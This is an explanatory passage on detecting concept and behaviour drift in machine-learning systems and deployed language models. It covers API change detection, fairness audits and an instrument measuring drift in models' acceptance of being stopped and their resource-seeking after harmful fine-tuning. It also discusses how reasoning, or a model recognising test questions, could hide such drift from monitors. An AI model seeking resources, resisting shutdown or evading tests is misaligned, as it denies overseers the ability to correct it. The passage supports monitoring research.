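The same ambiguity affects averages. Suppose the system and the panel disagree on 10 of 200 cases, and both then reverse their judgement on the same 30 of the other 190. The disagreement rate stays at 5%, although each has reversed 15% of its judgements.

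Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, studies cases in which only the reference changes, because someone openly rewrites the definition. If a bank's rule for suspicious transactions changes from "over 5,000" to "over 3,000", the correct label changes for stored transactions between the two amounts, and the data stays the same. In notation, the affected set is

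{x : r₀(x) ≠ r₁(x)}

A bank that has both versions of the rule can identify the affected records without a drift detector. Lamaakal's method re-examined 14.7% of the stored records and found 94.6% of the affected ones.

A system may not follow such a change even when it receives the new definition. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers kept 1,000 health conversations and their answers fixed but reversed the criteria for judging the answers. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few of the failures may come from bad reversals, although the researchers checked the criteria by hand.

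A change in raters' standards can also make a system look better than it is. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between rounds, the researchers tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10, but an unchanged idea from a published paper scored 0.44 points higher. Subtracting each scientist's change on the unchanged idea left the AI ideas 0.16 points lower than in the first round, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

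That interval includes the original gain of 0.29, and the rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant either, so the study doesn't establish that the scientists became more lenient. But the same person's ratings of the same idea varied so much that the raw gain was weak evidence of a better system.

To find out whether the learner or the world changed, a researcher can compare each with its own past. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applies this idea to language-model products whose answers are scored by another language model. If the scores fall, the product may be worse or the scoring model may have changed. Li therefore has the current scoring model repeatedly rate a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so a shift in their scores suggests that the scoring model has changed. If both appear to have changed,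 Li's rule reports only the change in the scoring model, because its scores for the product are no longer reliable.

This works only while the stored human ratings remain the right standard. Li notes that if the meaning of a criterion changes, the gap between the scoring model and the old ratings could reflect a change in the world.

### A changed concept may be a better one

Clear evidence that a system has changed doesn't show that it has become worse. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two interpretations of society's growing attention to harm. One is that people have learned to notice harm they used to ignore or tolerate, and the other is that they have become over-sensitive. Both accept that the concept of harm has widened, so measuring the widening can't show which is right.

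The same is true of a system's concepts. Suppose a model once denied that controlling a partner's money could be abuse, and the panel agreed. After further training, the model counts it as abuse. The improvement looks like an error when measured against the panel's old verdict r₀(x). Comparing the model with a current panel doesn't fully solve this, because both could have moved in the wrong direction. Whether the new judgement is better depends on reasons and evidence about the case itself, such as what happens to people whose partners control their money.

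### Replaying fixed cases to saved versions

Learner drift is easier to study than drift in the world in one respect, because an engineer who has saved the old version of a model can give the old and new versions the same cases. P(X) is then identical by construction, so any change in the answers must come from the system. A stream presents each input once, so comparing two periods usually involves different inputs.

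Using the same cases for both versions also removes much of the noise. Suppose the old version judges 20% of cases harmful and the new one 21.5%. If each version judged a different random sample of 1,000 cases, chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so a 1.5-point rise would be weak evidence of a change. If both judged the same 1,000 cases, the engineer could read every case on which they differ. Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Kaplan first compares two samples from the same version, which should show no difference.

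An engineer can also replay a new case on last year's version to find out whether a surprising judgement comes from the new kind of case or the new version. Saved versions can help date a change. If a judgement changed once and stayed changed, ten replays are enough to find the change among 1,000 versions, because each replay halves the number of versions left to search.

All this depends on saving everything that affects the judgement, including the model's weights, instructions, settings and stored notes. Recording a provider's fixed model name isn't enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's behaviour halved in seven weeks although the model's identifier didn't change, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The cause is unknown. The paper recommends repeating some old cases whenever researchers combine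 data from different dates.

The reference is harder to replay, because researchers can keep a panel's old verdicts but can't ask the panel as it was five years ago to judge a new case.

### How an adaptive learner hides a change

A learner that trains on labels from the reference often ends up in the last cell of the table, because when the reference changes, the learner follows and the two agree again. This happened in the simulations by Minato and colleagues described earlier, in which CUSUM monitored the errors of an Adaptive Random Forest.

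CUSUM can collect evidence only until the forest recovers. If the error rate rises by Δe and recovery takes W examples, the sum grows by about W · (Δe − δ), where δ is CUSUM's tolerance. Minato and colleagues prove that if this total falls short of the alarm threshold by a gap g, the chance of an alarm before recovery is at most

W · exp(−2g²/W)

An alarm becomes extremely unlikely once the gap between the sum and the threshold is large compared with the chance variation in W examples. Suppose the error rate rises by 33 percentage points for 80 examples and δ is 0.01. The sum grows from zero to about 26. With a threshold of 50, the gap is about 24, and the chance of an alarm before recovery is at most 1 in 36,000.

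A larger drift causes more errors per example but also a faster recovery. In the simulations, the average peak of CUSUM's sum was about 5 for a jump of 3 points in the error rate, 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, and only 19 for a jump of 50 points. CUSUM with a threshold of 25 therefore detected many medium-sized drifts but few of the largest. Minato and colleagues call this the "blind spot paradox". The SEA generator produces jumps of at most 21 points, which helps explain why earlier benchmarks did not reveal the problem.

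Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error, and the first tree replacement removed only 0.7%. But tree replacements had a large effect on detection. The table gives results from replaying the same streams with parts of the adaptation switched off, for a jump of 33 points and a threshold of 50.

| What the forest could do after the drift | Drifts detected in 100 runs |
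|---|---|
| Learn and replace trees freely | 0 |
| Learn and make only the first replacement | 18 |
| Learn without replacing any trees | 49 |

These figures are compatible because the percentages are shares of a very large total. For instance, a forest that stopped learning would make 1,320 extra mistakes over 4,000 examples after a jump of this size. The first replacement's 0.7% would be about nine of those mistakes, which can determine whether a sum close to 50 reaches the threshold. Even without replacements, ordinary learning hid about half of the drifts.

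The problem affects detectors that need errors to persist. On simulated financial data, EDDM found 882 of 1,080 drifts when monitoring the errors of a Hoeffding tree and none when monitoring those of the adaptive forest. Minato and colleagues extend their argument to DDM and ECDD without testing either detector for this effect. The extension to ECDD is doubtful because, at the recommended setting, ECDD's fast average covers only about five examples, so a short burst of errors can trigger it.

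Detectors that compare windows avoid this particular problem, but they have others:

- **ADWIN** has to run its test as often as the forest's internal detectors do. When both tested at every example, it missed fewer than 5% of drifts with jumps above 30 points. When it tested only every 32 examples, the default in a common library, it missed more than half of those above 35 points.
- **KSWIN** detected every drift in the financial data, where the error rate before the drift was zero. On simulated streams with some normal errors, it raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 examples and detected 71% of drifts, compared with 93% for CUSUM and 89% for ADWIN.

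An operator can instead lower CUSUM's threshold. A threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 20 and 40 points, but for jumps below 12 points no threshold detected them reliably without too many false alarms. If the forest doesn't adapt, the monitor no longer has to detect drift before the forest adjusts to it, but accuracy falls by up to 24 points. Minato and colleagues also suggest delaying the forest's learning until the monitor raises an alarm, but they have not tested this. Their simulated drifts were mostly abrupt, and they leave open whether neural networks hide drift in the same way.

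Testing the model on fixed cases also avoids the race. When the hospital's guideline changes, its adaptive model makes extra mistakes only until it has learned the new threshold. But the model's judgement of a patient with a reading of 135 changes permanently, so a comparison with the saved version will still show the difference months later.

### Language drift under reinforcement learning

Training can also change how a model uses words while its answers remain correct. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) compares two ways of training models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example solutions, including the reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only a correct final answer, so the reward does not keep the reasoning close to ordinary language.

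One of Sullivan and Koller's examples is a word problem about a man who adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer. Grooming costs $100, with a 30% discount for new customers. A model trained with RLVR wrote that "the total cost of the dog" was $100, subtracted $30, and correctly answered $70. It had used the phrase to mean the cost of the grooming, which a monitor that checked only answers would have missed. A single example could be a slip rather than a settled new usage, so they also looked for a general pattern.

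They define language drift as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between human text P and the model's text π for the same prompts. It is large when the model gives a very low probability to something people would write. They prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps the drift below a fixed limit, while RLVR allows it to grow without limit. The proof does not establish that RLVR usually causes such growth.

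They also prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit permits a higher expected reward, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may therefore cost performance. But their measure also counts the loss of human mistakes as drift. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it makes their mistakes only once in a million attempts. The divergence is

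0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.999999) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.000001) ≈ 1.06

It grows without limit as the mistakes become rarer, however clear the reasoning is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning has to lower the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning, provides more direct evidence of a tradeoff. Sullivan and Koller note that a penalty for this mixing made the model's reasoning more readable but reduced its performance.

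In their own experiment, they trained three small models on school mathematics, running each kind of training five times per model. To test how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and asked other language models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. They then repeated the test with other runs of the same model as readers. Negative scores in the table mean the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning.

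| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Readability for other models | Readability for other runs of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn new skills, and their reasoning became harder to read. The pattern held when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. This supports their hypothesis that language drift arises when RLVR teaches a model something new, although the evidence comes from only three small models and one dataset.

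The test is also indirect, because it measures how well a reader can predict the answer, and that may depend on the order and length of the reasoning as well as on the meaning of words. The supervised models had trained on human-written solutions, so it is unsurprising that their reasoning was easier to follow.

The last column suggests that separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma drifted in different directions, since they were worse at reading one another's reasoning than the supervised runs were. A second model with the same starting point and training data may therefore interpret the first poorly.

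## Change detection applied to deployed language models

An engineer who has saved two versions of a language model can compare them by running both on the same cases. Most people who depend on a model can't do this, because they use it through a provider's API, which returns replies but doesn't expose the weights. Researchers have adapted drift detection to models that are available only through an API, but a report that a model "has drifted" can mean three different things.

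An assistant that writes advertisements for flats can change in three ways, and one change can occur without another. Its model changes if the provider alters the weights, the standing instructions or the machines that run it. Its behaviour changes if it calls tiny flats "cosy" more often. Its concept of honesty changes if it no longer counts that wording as dishonest. A provider may compress the weights without visibly affecting the advertisements, and an assistant may use "cosy" more often while still classing that wording as dishonest when asked.

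### The 2023 comparison of GPT versions

In an early comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that they found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. Performance rose on some tasks and fell on others. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again. Kaplan gives the rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. Such rates are needed to tell whether a 5% disagreement between March and June would be more than chance.

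The March and June versions were publicly released as different versions, so this comparison is evidence about behaviour and doesn't test whether anyone can detect a hidden change. The comparison also took thousands of queries. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later project ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

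### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues designed a test cheap enough to run every hour. At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the system picks a token. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token. The test sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests one token in reply.

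An unchanged model doesn't return exactly the same numbers each time, because other users' requests and differences between machines affect the arithmetic. The test therefore compares averages over two samples of replies. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two samples, and n different tokens appear, the statistic is

S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

When a token is missing from one reply's list, the test uses the lowest value in that list, since the missing token can't have been more probable. If three tokens go from averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.4 and −3.3, S is 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain a difference of that size.

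To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The log-probability test had an average AUC of 0.92, where AUC is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. A test based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.88, and one that applies maximum mean discrepancy to longer replies reached 0.67. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, because one LoRA step moved the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

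#### The alarm rule and the 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) for more than four months. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

This rule is much stricter than the laboratory test. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means a token became 2.7 times more or less likely. If a provider suddenly swaps the model and the average token's log probability shifts by 2.0, the gap between the windows grows by about 0.08 an hour and reaches 1.0 after 12 hours. Like other detectors, this rule can miss slow drift, because it compares adjacent windows. With a steady shift of 0.01 an hour, the two windows would never differ by more than 0.24.

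The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 were in models with openly published weights, whose users might expect more stability. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly.

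These alarms are evidence that something about the served model changed, but they don't identify what. Either new weights or a new software library can trigger one. In one case the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider decoded them. A model's first token after "x" also has no direct bearing on the quality of its advice. The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway did.

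### A cheaper test for APIs that return only text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by choosing prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. Their argument concerns the "temperature" T, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by a gap g, the first has probability

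p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At temperature T = 0.001, two tokens with equal logits each have a probability of 50%. If a small update changes the gap between their logits from 0 to 0.01, the first token's probability jumps to 99.995%. At T = 1, the same update raises it only to 50.25%. If the gap starts at 1, the model picks the same token before and after the update at low temperature, so the change can't be detected.

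For small updates, the evidence per reply is proportional to p · (1 − p) / T². At a tie, p · (1 − p) is ¼, so the evidence grows without limit as T falls. Away from a tie, p · (1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, and the evidence disappears. The paper proves this for any number of tokens, except for the rare updates that leave the tied scores equal.

B3IT sends each of many one-token prompts three times at temperature zero and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. Rounding and small variations between runs make near-ties for the most likely token behave like ties, although exact ties should almost never occur. B3IT then collects 50 reference replies for each of five of the kept prompts. Each later check takes three new replies per prompt and computes their total variation distance from the reference replies.

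Three replies are a very small sample. If both answers are equally likely and nothing has changed, the distance for one prompt is 1/6 with probability 3/4 and 1/2 with probability 1/4, which averages 0.25. If the model now always gives the same answer, the distance is always 1/2. Averaging over five prompts helps, because when nothing has changed, all five distances reach 1/2 in only about one in 1,000 checks.

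On altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one usable prompt for about three-quarters of them. The researchers also checked a separate set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for four days and then above 0.5 for the next four. One of the eight coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model had been redirected to an entirely different model. The other seven had no such outside confirmation, and neither did the 2025 alarms. Like log-probability tracking, B3IT detects that the served model changed but does not measure its behaviour on real tasks.

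### Comparing large samples of text

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, measured features of the text such as word count and sentiment, and compared two collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each feature. As a check, they split each of five models' texts into two halves of 11,000 and compared the halves on a measure of how predictable the texts were. None of the five tests found a difference at the 5% level, which is correct because both halves came from the same model.

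Another experiment measured how well the test works if a provider replaces the model while someone is still collecting text. It compared pairs of collections containing slightly different mixtures of writing from two OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts in each collection, the test on word count detected a three-percentage-point difference in the mixture in 97% of pairs, but never detected a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point difference in 84% of pairs. The paired collections probably shared many of their texts, because a test at the 5% level should flag about one unchanged pair in 20 by chance, yet for many features it flagged none. Independent samples would give noisier results.

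Dima and colleagues also showed that a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. They added a line to a Llama model's instructions telling it to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Over 3,000 book reviews, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The opposite line, about being the brightest and happiest, also lowered it, to 0.48. The individual reviews still looked normal. A shift in sentiment has no clear connection to harm or honesty.

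### An audit that went out of date

Facchini measured how language models behave in a decision where fairness matters. The models read a startup's pitch, in which only the founder's name and university varied, and decided whether to invest and how much. The audit made 248,400 API calls over 13 months.

Facchini first tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only one was still available under the same identifier and access route, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as much as before. The other models' successors also favoured these founders, by different amounts. A fairness audit's estimate of the size of a bias can therefore become out of date even when the direction of the bias stays the same.

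This shows that behaviour changed under the same model name. The provider may have replaced the model or changed only its settings or safety filters, and we can't tell which from the replies. A smaller premium for elite universities also doesn't show that the model now has a different concept of fair treatment.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

None of these studies reports how large a change in harmful behaviour it could have missed. Kaplan's October 2026 paper treats this as a calibration problem, like checking a laboratory scale. A good scale should give the same reading each time it weighs the same object, read 100 grams for a 100-gram weight, and have a stated precision.

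The instrument is a fixed set of prompts on three subjects. Thirty questions test self-interest by checking whether the model declines access or resources that its task doesn't need. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six paraphrases. The last 35 prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model sorts the replies into categories, one of which counts as "aligned". Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies.

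#### The null test and the resolution

Each version of a model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 such tests on self-interest, the samples typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 tests, the number expected by chance.

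The smallest drift the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% detection rate. For self-interest, this threshold was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Qwen with reasoning gave aligned answers about 95% of the time and Llama about 63%. A yes-or-no result varies most near 50%, so Llama's answers had about five times the variance of Qwen's with reasoning.

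The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Adding questions therefore helps more than finding a better classifier, but halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Paraphrases of existing questions are a poor substitute for new ones because answers to the same question tend to agree. Kaplan's confidence intervals treat the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units.

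#### Known doses of harmful data

Kaplan produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The reference for each is the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Comparing with the original model would have been misleading, because even fine-tuning on correct answers made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests.

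The table gives the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points. The last column gives how far Qwen's internal activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
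| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

Fine-tuning on risky financial advice moved Llama's answers by 41 points compared with fine-tuning on prudent advice, so the effect isn't specific to medicine. Harmful examples in the prompt had no such effect. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question, unmodified Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score with correct exchanges. However, the model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of space.

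#### Why one overall score missed the drift

Before the main experiments, Kaplan tried a broader set of questions covering seven aspects of alignment. Fully harmful training lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points (95% interval for the change: −8.2 to +2.4). But self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

If the seven aspects counted equally and the other five had stayed the same, falls of 18 and 16 points would lower the average by 4.9 points. Even a fall of that size would lie within the interval, so the overall score was unlikely to reveal the drift, just as the courier company's error rate hid the island parcels. Looking at each aspect separately brings back the problem of multiple tests, because the largest of seven noisy changes tends to be an overestimate. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the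 two aspects that stood out, and these showed a fall in self-interest of 12 points instead of 18.

#### Why reasoning hid the drift

At 75% harmful data, Qwen's answers with reasoning on were within about three points of the reference. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference, lowering the measured drift from 21 points to 5, although the model usually hadn't finished by then.

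One possible cause is that the training examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of a pause, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or one repeated sentence. The drift was about 15 points with this filler, 23 with neither filler nor reasoning, and 5 with real reasoning. This suggests that both the content and the pause matter, but the effect of the filler was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons. Reasoning also pushed every version towards 100% aligned answers, which leaves less room for differences but can't explain a gap of 30 points.

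Kaplan found little sign of another possible explanation, that the model reasoned its way to a harmful position and then concealed it. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation directly, but nobody has yet reported doing this with Kaplan's instrument. Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money, so a model that passed its test with reasoning on could behave much worse once deployed.

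#### How far the calibration reaches

Kaplan argues that the classifier need not be more capable than the model under test, because its biases are the same before and after a change and so cancel. However, they cancel fully only when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The classifier that scored medical advice recognised 77% of answers from the harmful dataset. If it misses the same share of harmful answers everywhere, a measured rate of 54% corresponds to a true rate of about 70%, so the measured drift is smaller than the real drift. The classifier would miss a change entirely if it couldn't recognise any of the answers affected.

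The evidence comes from two small models that Kaplan altered on purpose. The questions look like test questions, so a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could avoid detection. Among the self-interest questions, answers to those that looked most like a test drifted at least as much as answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring for accidental drift but not for deliberate concealment.

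### Whether a concept changed

Kaplan's experiments show that behaviour changed in models whose weights were known to have changed, but they don't show whether any concept changed. The self-interest questions are about what the model would do. A model that gives bad medical advice may have come to regard it as safe, or it may still identify the same advice as harmful when asked to judge it. The results fit both possibilities, because Kaplan didn't ask the fine-tuned models to judge fixed pieces of advice.

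The internal readings are more direct, since they don't depend on what the model writes. They track the dose of harmful training well, but they also respond to harmless training. In Qwen, fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and harmful answers shifted it further by about half as much. Yet the correct advice made Qwen's answers about self-interest no less aligned. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. A shift in the reading is good evidence that something inside the model changed, but it doesn't show that the concept of power-seeking changed, even if the direction is labeled "power-seeking".

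A model that has become more likely to answer "yes" will call more cases harmful even if its concept of harm has not changed. Asking whether the same cases are harmless would help to distinguish this bias from a change in the concept, because the bias would increase the number of "yes" answers to both questions.

### Monitoring conversations as they happen

Fixed questions cover only what their author thought to ask. A monitor could also use a system's real conversations, but these break the assumption that examples are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes a framework for this case. It records each interaction as a triple of prompt, response and feedback, and reduces it to a score Z, such as whether a person had to correct the reply. The alarm comes at the first time t when a statistic W of all the scores so far exceeds a threshold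 b:

τ = min { t : W(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b }

CUSUM is a detector of this form. The hard part is choosing b. A user who gets a poor answer will rephrase the question, so one failure makes certain later prompts more likely. Xie therefore defines change as a change in the distribution of the next score given the history, rather than in the distribution of scores taken separately.

Daily checks also raise the risk of a false alarm, as does testing more features. Xie recommends "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantees hold however often someone checks. After an alarm, old guarantees about the system's accuracy may no longer apply, and the operator may have to estimate them again from new data.

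Xie's paper is a discussion with no experiments, so it provides no evidence of any of the three kinds of change. It does explain why the source of an alarm is harder to find in a deployed language model than in ordinary stream learning. The prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and the rules about refusals can all change, and any of these changes can affect the same score.

### Changes of meaning in populations of agents

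In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled up to 750 posts at a time from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, about every six hours in April and May 2026. Kopteva used one fixed embedding model to turn the posts into vectors, then tracked the average similarity between posts within each sample and the cosine distance between the average vectors of consecutive samples.

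Kopteva removed the linear trend from both series and applied a changepoint method called PELT. Unlike an alarm, it looks back over the whole record. It divides the series into intervals so as to minimise

(variation within the intervals) + penalty · (number of boundaries)

The number of changepoints detected depends largely on the penalty. As the penalty rose, the count fell from 22 to 12 to 5 in the similarity series, and from 17 to 5 to 3 in the distance series. Kopteva treats these changepoints only as candidates, and would count one as a real transition only if another measure, such as vocabulary, changed at the same time.

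The vocabulary results show why such checks matter. Entropy, which measures how evenly the posts use different words, depended strongly on the number of posts. In the raw figures, the difference between April and May changed direction when Kopteva left out six small samples. After correction for sample size, entropy among the 200 most common words fell from 6.30 to 6.14 bits, which is like going from 79 equally common words to 70. It still fell when the small samples were left out. Neighbouring samples also had more similar vocabularies in time order than in shuffled order, so the changes had some continuity.

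These measurements show that what a population of agents wrote changed. They are weak evidence about any model or concept, because Kopteva didn't control which agents posted, what instructions they had or what they were discussing. The feed also contained many near-identical automated posts about minting digital tokens. If agents began to use "harm" in a new way, their average vector might hardly move, while a week with many token promotions could move it a lot.

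## Which methods could monitor value concepts

A monitor for a value concept such as honesty could track how a system sorts cases, for example whether it calls the "cosy" advertisement dishonest when asked. It could also track how the system represents the concept internally, in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a case. Xie recommends building monitors on the observable record first and treating internal representations as an optional refinement, because these representations differ between models and outsiders often cannot access them.

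To track how the system sorts cases, an engineer needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases that every version judges. Most of the cases should lie fairly near the boundary of the concept, since a small shift won't change the verdict on an obvious fraud. But if a case is so close that either verdict is equally likely, two runs of the same version will disagree on it half the time. The engineer can choose cases that the first version judges the same way in all ten runs, but should then run that version again for the baseline, because the runs used for selection make the system look steadier than it is. A case with a 90% chance of the verdict "honest" gets it ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

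### The methods compared

The verdicts in this table are inferences from what each method assumes, not experimental results.

| Method | Input | What must hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-based detectors | Disagreements between the system and a human panel | The panel's standard is right and stays the same | Usable with changes |
| Sliding windows | The system's judgements in two recent periods | Drift is fast and the mix of cases is stable | Unsuitable |
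| Fixed reference window | Old and new judgements of the same anchor set | The starting point was acceptable | Usable |
| Label-free tests | Live requests | A change in the concept also changes the requests | Unsuitable, except for checking the anchor set |
| Localization | Changed and unchanged verdicts, sorted by topic | Each topic contains enough cases | Usable |
| Stored models | Saved versions of the system | Engineers saved everything that affects a judgement | Usable |
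| Adaptive models and ensembles | A stream of new labels | The latest labels are correct | Unsuitable |
| Embedding comparison | Activations of two versions on the same cases | Differences in coordinates don't pass for changes in the concept | Usable with changes |

Error-based detectors need changes because a rise in disagreement between the system and the panel may come from either one. To find the source, an engineer can run the same detector on two more series, one comparing the system's verdicts with its earlier ones and the other comparing the panel's verdicts with its earlier ones. CUSUM suits this better than DDM because a value concept may stay stable for years before it drifts, and DDM's detection delay grows with the length of the stable period.

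The main argument against sliding windows is that they can miss slow drift. If one verdict in 1,000 changes each week, always in the same direction, neighbouring weeks differ by only one verdict, but after a year 52 verdicts differ from those of the first week.

Label-free tests on live requests can't detect that a system has begun to accept the word "cosy", because people may keep sending the same advertisements. If the tests were run on the system's written replies, they would respond to changes in tone and length as well as changes in judgement.

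Saved model versions are useful for monitoring value concepts because a person can review the cases on which the versions disagree. An adaptive ensemble would instead use the latest labels to choose between them.

### Why automatic adaptation does not carry over

Adaptive learners treat new labels as correct, but when a value concept drifts, the new labels may be wrong. Suppose an assistant learns from the approval of estate agents, who increasingly accept "cosy" for tiny flats. An ensemble would eventually drop the models that still classify this use as unacceptable, as DWM dropped the expert that was right about the newsletters, and those models could no longer be used to show the change.

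Automatic responses can be more cautious than this. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a controller that requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate:

bound = error rate in the sample + margin for chance

If the bound is below a set limit, the controller may recalibrate or adapt the model. Otherwise it stops making unverified predictions, hands cases to a person, and prepares to retrain or return to an earlier version. On two image datasets and one artificial stream, this approach had almost no periods of unsafe operation and did better than constant adaptation.

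The margin between the observed error rate and its upper bound can be large. With 10 mistakes in 200 labels, the observed rate is 5%, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of 13.7% for a single check. A bound that holds over many checks would be higher.

The guarantee also covers only agreement with the labels. If the reviewers have come to accept "cosy", the sampled error will be low and the controller will let the model adapt. The controller distinguishes changes in the inputs, in the concept and in a subgroup, but has no category for labels that have become wrong. For value concepts, it seems safer to keep the fallback and the return to an earlier version, and to let people who have read the affected cases decide whether to accept a changed concept.

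### A weekly test on 1,000 cases

Suppose a company puts 1,000 anchor cases to its assistant every week and also runs them again on a saved baseline version. One week, the assistant calls 40 cases dishonest that the baseline called honest, and 20 cases differ the other way. If nothing has changed, each of these 60 flips is equally likely to go in either direction. A paired sign test therefore treats them like 60 coin tosses:

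z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

Chance produces a difference this large about once in 100 tests, so the result passes a single test at the 5% level. But over 52 weekly tests, an unchanged system would produce at least one such result in about 40% of years. The Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted risk of a false alarm per test from 5% to about 0.1%. This requires a z of 3.3, which the result doesn't reach. With 60 flips, the split would have to be at least 43 to 17 to pass.

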